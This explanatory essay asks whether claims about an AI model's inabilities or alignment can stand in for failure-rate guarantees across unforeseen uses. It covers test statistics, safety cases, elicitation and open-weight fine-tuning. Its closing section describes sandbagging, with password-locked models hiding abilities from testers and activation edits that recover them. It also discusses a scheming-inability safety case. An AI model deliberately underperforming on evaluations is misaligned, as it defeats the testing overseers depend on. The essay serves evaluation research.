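# Can claims about an AI model replace guarantees about how it will be used?

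## What is the difference between a guarantee about uses and a claim about a model?

A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot or coding agent, is a single trained system that people can use for a wide range of tasks. Before releasing one, its developer tests it and decides whether it is safe enough for people to use. The test results can support two kinds of statement. A guarantee about uses is a statement that the model fails no more often than a given rate across a given range of situations. A claim about the model is a statement about what it can do or would choose to do, for example that it cannot plan a serious cyberattack, or that it would not choose to do serious harm, whatever anyone asks of it.

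The difference matters because people keep finding new uses for a model after testing ends, and a failure rate measured on the old uses doesn't cover them. Some researchers and developers therefore base part of their safety argument on claims about the model. It is hard to know how well these claims hold for new uses, since most of the evidence for them also comes from tests.

### What a clean test record establishes

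A use distribution is the range of situations a model encounters and how often each one occurs. For a chatbot, that might be a lot of homework help, a fair amount of legal drafting and a few requests for something dangerous. A use-distribution guarantee is a statement that failures are rare when inputs come from one stated distribution. A failure can be anything the tester cares about, such as a deleted database or a leaked password, as long as someone can recognize it by looking at an output.

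The simplest such guarantee takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a tester draws n situations independently from the use distribution, runs the model on each, and sees no failures. Call the model's true failure rate p, which nobody knows. The model gets through one test cleanly with probability 1 − p, so it gets through all n with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. How large could p be before a clean record became a real surprise? If "surprise" means a chance of 5% or less, the borderline value of p solves

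(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above 3/n, a clean record would occur less than one time in twenty, which is different from a 95% probability that the model is safe.

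Showing that a model rarely fails takes many trials. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 trials without a failure put the failure rate below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. If a model produces no harmful outputs on the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used test set, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. A model that did harm once in every thousand prompts would still pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

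All this assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. Test writers tend to produce prompts in families, each from a single template, and a model that handles one prompt in a family will probably handle the others. Kaur's rough correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 30,000 prompts provide about as much information as 8,800 independent ones.

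### When use differs from testing

Even if a developer runs 30,000 independent tests and sees no failures, the bound on the failure rate is 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000. That allows for about a hundred failures in a million uses of the tested kind.

Now let 1% of later use be of a kind the tester never sampled. Perhaps someone has connected the model to a tool that did not exist at the time. The 30,000 results contain no information about how the model behaves there. It might never fail, or it might fail every time, in which case the overall failure rate could be as high as

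0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0101

That is about 1%, which is a hundred times the bound and means about 10,000 failures in a million uses. Three million clean tests of the old kind would shrink the first term to almost nothing, but the total would still be about 1%, because nearly all of it comes from the part nobody sampled.

Distribution shift, a difference between the situations in testing and those in use, is often milder than this. The situations may be the same while their proportions change. Write Q(x) for how often situation x comes up in testing, P(x) for how often it comes up in use, and f(x) for the chance that the model fails in it. The failure rate in use is then

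Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ [P(x)/Q(x)] · Q(x) f(x)

If no situation is more than w times as common in use as in testing, none of the ratios in square brackets exceeds w, and the whole sum is at most w times the failure rate in testing. With w = 5, a bound of 1 in 10,000 loosens to 1 in 2,000, which is worse but still worth having. For a situation that testing never produced, Q(x) is zero, the ratio has no ceiling, and the bound disappears. (The derivation also takes f(x) to be the same in both settings, which need not hold if the model can tell that it is being tested.)

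Machine-learning theorists have long known this condition. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that where the source data do not cover the target, nobody can consistently estimate the target risk without further assumptions. Kaur makes the same point about red-teaming, where a run with no harmful outputs puts no upper limit on harm in deployment without an assumption linking the red-teaming and deployment distributions.

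There is some reason to doubt that assumption. Kaur compared AdvBench and another public red-team set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. On a measure of textual similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against each other and under 0.06 against the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic. The benchmarks may well resemble what attackers type, as their designers intended, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

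### Better statistics, same condition

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for bounding the chance that the next use will reveal a type of failure that testers have not yet seen. Ecologists have long faced a similar problem when estimating how likely the next animal they record is to belong to a new species. The method lets a tester check the bound after every test and stop once it is low enough, which would invalidate an ordinary confidence interval. In a trial on records of real coding-agent sessions, with failures sorted into 538 categories, it took about 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new type of failure was below 10%.

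So statistics can, in a sense, handle unknown unknowns, but only if the unseen failures lie inside a fixed target distribution, which in this experiment was the collection of sessions itself. Li and colleagues do allow a tester to sample from a different mix of tasks, provided that the ratio between the two distributions (w in the derivation above) is known and bounded. A tester can keep w bounded by drawing a set share of the tests from the target distribution, but this requires access to that distribution.

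The same condition applies to a much more elaborate theoretical result. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) certify the error rates of "judges", language models that read another model's output and label it safe or unsafe. PAC-Bayes theorems bound a system's error on new cases using its error on the cases at hand plus a penalty for the complexity of what it learned. Lamb and colleagues measure complexity as the number of bits needed to write down the change that training made to the judge. They compress that change severely, in one example from 576 bits to 80, which makes the bound informative. On BeaverTails, a dataset of 300,567 labelled examples, the certified error rates of their most compressed judges range from 0.169 to 0.226. A standard method of fine-tuning gets a certified error rate of 1.000, which guarantees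 nothing because no error rate can be higher than 1.

These certificates need no separate validation data, which helps when labelled examples are scarce, but each one applies to a single distribution. If an operator changes the monitored model, its sampling settings, its standing instructions or the mix of prompts, somebody has to recompute the certificate on a labelled sample from the new distribution. The method can certify judges on hostile inputs, as it does on one of the four benchmarks, which consists of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training). But it can't certify a judge for a use that nobody has invented yet, because there is no labelled sample of that use.

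Some shifts can be corrected, but the system then answers fewer inputs. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When out-of-scope requests made up 30% of traffic, the precision of a policy set beforehand fell to 0.753. Reweighting with the exact new proportions brought precision back to 0.935, but the share of inputs the system would answer dropped to 0.455. Reweighting could not help when the correct outcomes had changed but the inputs looked the same, because there was no change in the inputs to correct for.

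### Why a general-purpose model has no settled use distribution

For some technologies, engineers can specify the range of use in advance. In self-driving, they call the roads, speeds and weather a car is meant for its operational design domain. Once this is fixed, they can use calculations like those in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) to work out how many randomly chosen test cases a required failure rate calls for.

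A general-purpose model has no such document, or has one so broad that it excludes very little. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, traces part of the problem to the missing task definition. The people who commission a narrow system decide what counts as a right answer when they define its task. Open-ended text has no equivalent standard, and findings from one setting carry over poorly to the next, so each deployment needs its own evidence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with agents, which are models that use tools to act over many steps. Agents work on open-ended tasks and may behave in ways that are hard to predict before release.

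Releasing a model also changes the distribution of inputs it receives, so past traffic is an imperfect sample for a developer to test on. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists users, tasks, tools and interactions among the things that deployment can add. Some of the change comes from the model's own abilities. If a new model can work unattended for a day where its predecessor managed ten minutes, people will give it jobs they would never have given the old one, and a sample of last year's requests will contain none of those jobs. An agent also changes its own later inputs, because each action it takes affects the files, messages and people it then has to deal with.

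When a model is put to new uses, its old failure rate no longer bounds the new one. Its good behaviour may still carry over, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a difference between distributions does not by itself establish failure. A developer could restore the guarantee by permitting only a few specific applications, but the model would then lose most of what makes a general-purpose model worth having.

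### Claims about the model itself

A model-property claim is a statement about a model that its makers intend to be true whatever people use it for. Such claims can be about capabilities or propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. More precisely, a capability is what a model can do when someone makes it try, and a propensity is what it tends to do when left to choose.

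An inability claim is about capability, and holds that the model cannot perform a given dangerous task in any realistic setting. An alignment claim is about propensity, and holds that the model, given its motivations, will not choose to cause serious harm. Neither contains a list of uses or a frequency. Whether either claim extends to unforeseen uses depends on further premises about how abilities and motivations carry over from one situation to another.

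Methods for measuring capability are further along than methods for measuring propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that capability evaluators are moving from benchmark-specific scores towards measures that do not vary with the distribution of test items, by comparing a system's ability with how demanding each task is. Propensity is still mostly measured by averages. If a model refuses 98% of harmful requests, for instance, that figure depends as much on which requests the testers chose as on the model, so it is a figure about a use distribution. The paper proposes a formal model to close the gap and tests it on four traits: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. A disposition to cause serious harm is much harder to measure than any of these.

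A long record without dangerous outputs also doesn't easily support the claim that a model is unable to produce them. Kaur points out that if a model reproducibly gives a dangerous output, that is strong evidence of the ability. Even a very long run of ordinary prompts without such an output is very little evidence of inability, because a capable model would hardly ever produce one under those conditions either.

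Developers can set out claims of both kinds in a safety case, a format borrowed from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as an organised argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which people will use it. A safety case has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The paper sketches an example whose objective is to keep the probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. If the model handled a billion requests a year, the target would come to roughly one such event in 10¹⁶ requests. By the rule of three, it would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ clean tests to show that the model met this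 target, which is too many to run.

The sketch instead argues that the system could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried. For systems with much more dangerous capabilities, Buhl and colleagues suggest arguing that safeguards are effective, or making the alignment claim that the system will not use its capabilities to cause catastrophe. They concede that any such case will tend to be broad in scope, because nobody can assess every risk scenario for a widely released model one by one. They also concede that developers may have to fall back on cases for specific applications.

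The sketched scope is still limited to access through the developer's own interface, open to anyone with a free account. It allows for a year's expected improvement in prompting and in the software people build around the model, and for a certain amount of further training. The developer has to write a new case for anything beyond these limits. The scope places almost no restrictions on what users ask the model to do.

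## Why might a claim about the model cover uses nobody has foreseen?

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) covers both inability claims and alignment claims in a scheme that sorts the arguments for releasing an advanced AI system into four types. It explains them with the example of a robber and a diamond. In an inability argument, the robber doesn't steal the diamond because he is an infant who can't walk yet. In a control argument, he doesn't steal it because he is in jail. In a trustworthiness argument, he is simply someone who doesn't steal. In a deference argument, the head of the security firm says the diamond is secure and everyone else trusts that judgment.

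A control argument is partly about the model's surroundings, because controls restrain a model only while it operates within them. A deference argument relies on the judgment of an AI adviser, so somebody has to show that the adviser is trustworthy. The remaining two arguments, inability and trustworthiness, are about the model itself. Clymer and colleagues define trustworthiness as robustly behaving in an intended way, whereas an alignment claim attributes that behaviour to the model's motivations.

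### How a claim about one ability reaches every use

An inability argument has three premises, which concern some harm and some ability C:

- *Necessity*: every route from the model to the harm requires the model to have C.
- *Absence*: the model lacks C.
- *Persistence*: the model will go on lacking C for as long as people can use it.

If all three are true, no use of the model leads to the harm. To see why nobody needs a list of uses, let u stand for any use at all, H(u) for the statement that u leads to the harm, and C(u) for the statement that the model exercises C in u. Necessity gives

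H(u) → C(u), for every u

Absence and persistence together give

not C(u), for every u

and H(u) is therefore false for every u. No frequencies appear anywhere, so a change in how often each use comes up can't upset the result. Suppose that making a certain pathogen takes a skill in planning laboratory work, and a model doesn't have it. Then the model can't lend that skill to a terrorist typing questions into a chatbot, and it can't lend it to an automated laboratory that some company will open three years from now. However many uses people find, a given harm may have only a few bottlenecks, and analysts can study those in advance.

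Absence is the premise that developers test, usually with proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks chosen so that a model that fails them would also fail at the real task. Necessity and persistence depend partly on the world outside the model, so unforeseen uses can still make those premises false.

### Routes nobody thought of

In the version Clymer and colleagues describe, a red team identifies strategies a user or an AI system could use to cause the harm if there were no restrictions and anyone could download the model. The team then designs proxy tasks around those strategies. This works only if the team is roughly as good at finding strategies as the people and systems it is worried about, and Clymer and colleagues concede that red teams will inevitably miss some.

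So arguing that C is necessary for the harm still takes foresight, though of a more manageable kind. A novel use weakens the argument only if it makes the harm possible without C, and most novel uses won't.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has the same structure. Google identifies the "main foreseeable paths" by which a model could lead to severe harm, and defines its critical capability levels as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need. Google deems a model acceptable to deploy if it stays below these levels and below a lower set for less severe risks, because it should then lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to the harm. The necessity premise therefore covers only the main paths Google foresaw, and there is no threshold for a path that nobody there foresaw.

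Stephen Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, question a premise of Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and situational awareness, which is roughly an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in. If both abilities are necessary, a model that lacks either one can't cause severe harm.

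The reviewers looked for severe harm that hadn't required much stealth and gave two examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a single change went out through a privileged channel and the ordinary checks didn't stop it.

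These cases don't quite refute the premise. Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the $1 billion threshold the reviewers set for severe harm, and both events were accidents. A model that meant to cause an outage would need some stealth to pass its change off as routine. But it would probably need less than the most skilled human saboteur has, so the premise seems to set the required level too high. Lowering that level would make it more believable that the ability is necessary, but harder to show that a model lacks it, since more models can reach a lower level. This trade-off applies to any inability argument. For example, almost everything harmful a chatbot could do requires the ability to write sentences, which every chatbot has.

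The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the safety case covered harm from plain mistakes or harm from a person misusing a scheming model. An argument about stealth may not address either kind of harm.

### Staying unable

A model can gain an ability after testing. Clymer and colleagues imagine one that keeps learning while in use and, after hundreds of conversations with biology professors, infers steps it didn't know before towards making a weapon. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can train it further. Outsiders can also improve the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools or call other programs.

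Even if a model lacks C and never changes, a competitor could release one that has C, and someone could connect the two. The pair could then do what the original couldn't. It therefore matters which system an inability claim is about. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on assurance methods, notes that the system under assurance may be a bare model or an agent with its own scaffold and guardrails, and that adding another layer around it can create a new system to assure. Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether "AI model" in Google DeepMind's safety case meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and scaffolding.

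Developers can partly address this with a margin of safety. If the model fails even at much easier versions of the task, a modest improvement in scaffolding won't make it dangerous. Developers can also keep checking. Google, for example, reassesses a new version when its capabilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier justification, and tries to test with the kind of scaffolding people are likely to build. But as Barrett and colleagues point out, situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a product more useful, so developers will be under commercial pressure to add them.

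An inability claim has limits. Clymer and colleagues state theirs for "any realistic setting", which covers many situations, including unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power. But someone has to judge what is realistic, and may be wrong about what tools will exist in two years. The claim also holds only for a deployment window, a stated period of use, and extending the window requires a new assessment.

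A developer can argue that a model is safe because tests show it lacks dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues rate such arguments as practical and potentially strong, but expect them to stop working as models improve. A system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of those capabilities, so its developer would have to argue for its safety in another way.

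### The parallel argument from alignment

An alignment argument has three premises: the model's motivations rule out choosing serious harm, they govern what it does in new situations as well as familiar ones, and they persist. If all three are true, the model won't choose serious harm in any use, including one nobody has imagined.

An employer can trust an accountant not to steal without having watched her in every situation where she could. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) reason similarly in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training its Claude models. They write that rules "often fail to anticipate every situation", whereas good judgment can adapt to new ones, and they compare Claude to a senior professional who doesn't work from a checklist. They also think that narrow training has broad effects. A model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when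 that does the person no good, may come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person. If a bad trait learned in one setting can affect behavior in others, perhaps a good one can too, including in uses nobody has foreseen.

Anthropic hopes to achieve this, but that isn't evidence that it has. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that a given version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values, so they want Claude to put not undermining human oversight ahead of its other priorities. Human oversight is partly a safeguard in case one of the premises is false.

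Clymer and colleagues describe several ways these premises could fail. The premise about new situations would fail if a model found some unintended way to satisfy its preferences in a new setting. Something similar happened to people with drugs, which weren't available to ancestral humans and cause a good deal of trouble now that they're easy to get. The premise about persistence could fail if a model's preferences drifted over a long period of running, too slowly for a short evaluation to catch.

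Even if every premise holds, the conclusion is only about what the model chooses. Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An AI that buys apples because it thinks the operator likes apples is aligned in this sense, even if the operator prefers oranges. An aligned AI may also fail to notice that an action has a bad side effect. Such mistakes could matter a great deal if the AI controls a power grid, and a model in an unfamiliar use may well know less about the consequences of its actions. Askell and colleagues themselves list limited knowledge of the deployment context among the main reasons a model might be unsafe.

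A model can also understand its task perfectly well and still be helping the wrong person.

### Does safety depend on the context?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) base their objection in *AI safety is not a model property* on such cases. A phishing email tricks someone into opening a malicious link or attachment. The text may say only that a deadline is close and that the recipient should click to complete a task. The malicious content is on the linked page, and the model writes the email without access to it. The only way to make a model refuse to write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails, which would rule out marketing and much else. They make the same point about bioweapons, where most of a would-be terrorist's questions would concern synthetic biology in general. Because this kind of misuse doesn't require anyone to defeat the model's safety training, they want most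 defences to be outside the model. Against phishing, for example, they favour email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

The objection seriously weakens alignment claims about misuse, because the phisher can cause harm even if the model has excellent motivations. At best, such a claim covers harm the model can recognise.

An inability claim is less exposed to unforeseen uses, because an inability doesn't depend on context. If a model can't write a persuasive email, it can't write a persuasive phishing email, whoever asks and wherever the link leads. The same inability also rules out legitimate uses, such as writing a good marketing email. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want developers to treat capability control as a separate goal from alignment for a related reason. They argue that alignment often depends on context and preferences, while capability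 control sets hard limits that should hold even when someone is trying to get around them.

Narayanan and Kapoor are writing mainly about misuse. They think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, and they make an exception for material such as child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. O'Keefe's point is about where to put safeguards, and it could be right even if no statement about a model held across all uses.

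*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes two traditions of safety work. In downstream safety, the older tradition, engineers assess a product in the setting where people will use it. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home needs a limit on the force it can apply to frail residents. In a factory, the most important safeguard for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff come near. Upstream safety is the newer practice of assessing what a general-purpose model can do before anyone has chosen an application.

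Engineers have some experience of analysing a part without knowing where it will be used. The automotive standard ISO 26262 allows this, but McDermid and colleagues have found it difficult. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle and each front wheel, or to the rear only. Covering all these arrangements was more complex than analysing one actual design, and a language model can be used in far more ways than a motor can be fitted.

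This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can show a component to be safe everywhere. An inability claim is more modest than that. If a motor can't exceed a certain speed, it can't exceed it in any car. Whether the car is safe at that speed is a downstream question, and in an inability argument it is the necessity premise that has to answer it. (McDermid and colleagues have a separate doubt about absence, since they don't see how strong the argument can be without a full understanding of the model.)

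Some safety engineers would still reject this approach. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) follows the safety engineer Nancy Leveson in holding that safety emerges from a whole system and never belongs to a single component. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) dismisses claims about a component without a context of use as "merely technical artifice". But it also defines a safety claim as covering all *foreseen* states of a system and its environment, relative to the assumptions of the analysis. Studying the whole system adds the context that Narayanan and Kapoor find missing, but it doesn't by itself cover a use that nobody foresaw.

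### Other ways to handle an unforeseen use

Instead of relying on claims about the model, a developer can restrict what people use it for. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a system is acceptably safe for summarising documents within approved business environments. Nobody has to foresee other uses, because the developer forbids each one until someone has assessed it.

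Restricting use requires telling permitted uses from forbidden ones, which is often impossible from the wording of a request alone. Some safety systems try to infer the context from the request, but *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that attackers can easily invent it. The paper proposes checking the users instead, through their institutional affiliation or the kind of know-your-customer checks banks use. This might stop an anonymous phisher, but it would do less about a verified user who accidentally discovers a dangerous new use.

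Another option is to watch how people use the model and withdraw it if something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think that detecting misuse afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model, because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account and sometimes at the attack that followed. Monitoring works only if there are early signs of misuse and the harm is mild enough to tolerate until the developer notices them, which may be true of a phishing campaign but not of a pandemic. The developer must also be able to withdraw the model, which Clymer and colleagues note is possible only while the weights are secure. They suggest widening deployment in stages so that a rising rate of failures shows up early, but warn that many AI systems misbehaving together might give no such warning.

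A worst-case bound avoids the need for a watcher. Let f(x) again be the chance that the model fails in situation x, and suppose that f(x) is at most ε for every x in some defined set S. Then for any use distribution P whose situations all lie in S,

Σ P(x) f(x) ≤ ε

The bound holds however the mix of uses changes, as long as every input stays inside the set S. It requires exact definitions of S and of failure, and a mathematical proof that covers every input in S. Failure can be hard to define. In phishing, for example, the same email is harmless with one link and harmful with another. An inability claim doesn't need a formal boundary around the inputs, but it is less exact as a result.

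Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model privately, and the developer can no longer restrict or monitor its uses or withdraw it. Clymer and colleagues make secure weights a prerequisite for trustworthiness arguments too. An inability claim can still apply, since they state it for a model without restrictions, but it must remain true after any further training other people give the model, and the deployment window has no end date.

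## How can testing show that a model is unable to do something?

A single dangerous output is strong evidence that a model has an ability. Testers who never see one in a long series of tests have only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, even if they did their best to provoke it. After a hundred of their attempts fail, someone else may still succeed with a better prompt, better tools or more patience.

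Researchers use the word elicitation for efforts to bring out the best performance a model is capable of, by prompting, tools or further training. Write s(e) for the model's score on some set of tasks under elicitation method e. Let A be all the methods an attacker might use, and T the smaller set that the testers got through. Then

max of s(e) over T ≤ max of s(e) over A

A test measures how well a model performs with the methods the testers tried, but safety depends on the best performance any method could get from it. The test score is therefore a lower bound on the model's ability, while a claim of inability needs an upper bound. To get from one to the other, a developer has to argue how much untried methods could raise the score.

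### From an attacker to a test score

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. It begins with risk models, each combining an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the main example, a technically minded person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model doesn't raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next tier of attacker.

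Developers need to test at least the easiest risk models, meaning those that require the least skill. Goemans and colleagues reason that if a model can't help with the simplest harmful attack, it very probably can't help with a harder one. This inference lets a few tests stand in for many attacks. It is plausible, but it isn't certain, because language models sometimes fail at something simple while managing something that people find hard.

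The proxy tasks for this risk model are capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player must find a string of text hidden in a computer system. One set tests whether the AI model can discover vulnerabilities, and another tests whether it can exploit them. Failure implies that the model lacks the real ability, but a model that passes may or may not have it, since a real network is larger and messier than an exercise.

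To set the passing mark, evaluators need to know how a novice and an apprentice would score with only an internet search. They can then tell which model scores would amount to practical help. Goemans and colleagues would like to settle this with experiments, but they note that volunteers may not have real attackers' motivation or work under the same constraints. They also warn that commercial pressure gives evaluators a reason to pick tasks the model is bad at.

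A model's test score can be too low for two reasons. The testers may not try hard enough, or the model may underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. How hard testers should try depends on the attacker in the risk model. If the attacker is sophisticated, they should give the model tools and scaffolding, fine-tune it on relevant data, and continue until they know of no other technique that would predictably bring a large gain. A nation state might still have a private database of vulnerabilities that would make better training data than anything the testers have. Goemans and colleagues therefore propose a margin of safety, in the form of a conservative threshold.

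The template has a separate branch for novel cyberattacks, those unlike any already known. The tests can't cover an attack that needs none of the tested skills, and Goemans and colleagues doubt that anyone can list novel attacks in advance and test for them. Instead, the developer watches for them after release, revises the safety case when one appears, and keeps a procedure ready for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues concede that harm could spread faster than monitoring can catch it, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

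### How wide should the margin be?

Suppose a model solves 2% of the proxy tasks when testers prompt it and 20% after they fine-tune it, and the threshold is 50%. If the testers had only prompted it, they would have reported a margin of 48 percentage points, 18 of them only because they hadn't tried hard enough. The 30-point margin after fine-tuning still looks comfortable.

They look less so in terms of odds. A 2% success rate is odds of 1 to 49, 20% is 1 to 4, and 50% is 1 to 1. Fine-tuning multiplied the odds by about 12, and another factor of 4 would take the model to the threshold. That would happen if better tools doubled the odds and a better training set doubled them again. Odds are only one reasonable scale, but percentage points make gains near the bottom look smaller than they are. The 20% is also subject to sampling error. If it came from 20 successes on 100 tasks, the 95% confidence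 interval runs from about 13% to 29%.

An attacker can also simply try again. Suppose the model has an independent 20% chance of solving any given task on each attempt. Its chance of solving the task within k attempts is

1 − 0.8ᵏ

which is 49% for three attempts and 59% for four. The fourth attempt takes the model past the threshold with no new tools or training at all. But the same 20% could mean that the model always solves the same fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, and then a thousand attempts would add nothing. An average score can't distinguish these cases, so testers have to run each task many times. It matters, too, whether the attacker can tell when an attempt has worked, and whether a failed one gives him away.

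The margin must be large enough to cover all of this for as long as the claim is meant to hold. It must also cover mistakes in the threshold. For example, the 50% mark may be in the wrong place if the apprentices who set it were bored.

### Training a model to do its worst

Testers can shrink the part of the gap that comes from later training by doing the training themselves. Fine-tuning a model to do the feared task is probably the strongest test of inability in current use, and OpenAI used it before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Anyone can download and modify these open-weight models, so OpenAI accepts in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment should include the changes a malicious party could feasibly make.

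Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could collect specialised data but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role and trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, using OpenAI's own methods of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

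They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on such requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions with access to a web browser. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. They compared it with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold for dangerous capability. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of their main biology tests and did worse on the others. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

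For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and held back a professional-level set for the final test. Training raised scores on the professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and left them below o3's. The team also built five simulated networks in which a model had to chain several steps into a complete operation. Without hints, every model, including o3, scored 0%. Other elicitation techniques added no more than four percentage points.

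From a curve fitted to the scores, they also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on their own machine might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

These results support the inability claim well, but how long that support lasts depends on why the model failed. In most of the failures Wallace and colleagues saw, the model misjudged time limits, mishandled its tools or gave up on promising approaches too early. These problems have little to do with security, so more cyber training couldn't do much about them, which is somewhat reassuring. A better scaffold might help, however, and Wallace and colleagues list their simple scaffolds among the study's limitations. Their training data also contained no real-world examples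 of previously unknown flaws, and they didn't test whether additional pre-training, such as on the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out, would make the model more capable.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in either field. Another argument for the release was that other open-weight models already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests. This argument concerns how much harm one more model would add, and it could hold even for a model that was quite capable of harm. Wallace and colleagues point out that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could still make open models dangerous.

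A developer that releases weights has little to rely on except evidence that the model lacks dangerous abilities. It loses control over how people use the model. The first stage of the experiment shows that a determined user can train away refusals, and the same user could retrain the model's motivations. Goemans and colleagues therefore ask for more foresight in the risk models for an open release. A developer can try to remove a dangerous ability before release, but would then have to show that the same kind of training doesn't restore it.

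### When a model may be holding back

Everything so far assumes that a model performs as well as it can when testers push it to. A model that deliberately underperforms is sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, and regarded it mainly as a future problem. Researchers have since studied sandbagging in model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw to see whether a test would find it. A common kind is the password-locked model, which researchers train to answer well when the prompt contains a password and badly otherwise, so they know exactly how much ability is hidden.

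In 2025 Hofstätter and colleagues compared elicitation methods on such models in *The Elicitation Game*. Prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities, while steering the model by adding to its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, failed. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, overturned part of that result. They ran a model in its honest state and its sandbagging state, averaged the activations in each, and took the direction v that leads from one average to the other. Then they changed each activation h at a few chosen layers to

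h − (h·v)v + tv

where v has length one and t is the typical honest value along it. The formula deletes whatever the model had computed in that direction and puts the honest value in its place.

Recovery is the accuracy regained divided by the accuracy the lock had suppressed. If a model scores 90% with the password and 30% without it, and the edit brings it to 87%, the recovery is 57/60, or 95%. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, recovery on multiple-choice questions ranged from 94% to 101%, which matched fine-tuning without changing the models' weights. In one model studied closely, accuracy hardly moved until the edited value was about 60% of the way from locked to honest, and then it jumped. Smaller nudges would have stopped short of that threshold, which may be why the earlier steering failed.

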